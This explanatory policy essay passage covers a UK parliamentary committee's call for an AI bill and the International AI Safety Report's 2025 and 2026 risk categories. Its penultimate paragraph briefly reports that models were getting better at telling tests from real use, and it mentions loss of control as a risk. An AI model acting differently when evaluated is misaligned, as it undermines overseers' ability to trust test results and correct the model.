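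On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator to deal with severe risks to human rights. This proposal is much broader than Labour's manifesto promise, because a general AI law could cover a council's benefits software as well as a frontier model. The proposal would also reverse the approach of the 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators in each sector.

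People wronged by software often cannot tell whether to complain under data protection, discrimination or consumer law. This is a good argument for a single regulator, which could handle the whole complaint. But that regulator would need to understand mortgages, policing, medicine and pathogens, and its staff might end up repeating the argument about priorities that governments had at Bletchley. The committee can press ministers and publish evidence, but it cannot make them introduce a bill.

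### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley did more than any summit to bring present harms and catastrophic risk into one document. Bengio's group published an interim version just before the Seoul summit as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. About a hundred experts contributed, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel.

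The writers classified risks by how the harm comes about, without separating present harms from future ones or large harms from small. The 2025 edition has three categories:

- **Malicious use:** fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable products, bias, and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** lost jobs, the gap in AI research between countries, market concentration, environmental damage, and threats to privacy and copyright.

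Each category contains harms that people were already suffering, and the first two also contain possible catastrophes. Fabricated sexual images are grouped with an AI-assisted pandemic because both involve somebody using AI to do harm, and bias is grouped with loss of control because both involve a system doing something its developers did not intend. British officials had made a similar connection in their discussion paper of October 2023.

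The classification is useful to governments because the remedy for a risk often depends on its cause. Police and access controls can help against malicious users, but they won't correct a faulty model, and a reliable model can still put people out of work. But the classification doesn't help a minister decide which risk to spend money on first. The report acknowledged that experts agreed on little about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, others likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

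The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, keeps the three categories but covers fewer subjects in them, concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Malicious use still covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are now limited to unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks to effects on jobs and human autonomy, including reliance on AI companions and trusting automated answers too readily. Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration no longer have their own sections.

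The 2026 edition's shorter list left room for more detail on each risk, and there was a lot of new evidence to cover. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers had also found that models were getting better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. But the shorter list was less balanced than the 2025 edition's. Although the 2026 edition still covered present harms in its passages on deepfakes, scams and jobs, it no longer had a separate category for discrimination, which had been central to Biden's order and to Harris's idea of AI safety.

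The United States declined to support the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio confirmed to TIME. The report could be published without US approval because it presents evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so governments did not have to agree on what to do before it described the risks.
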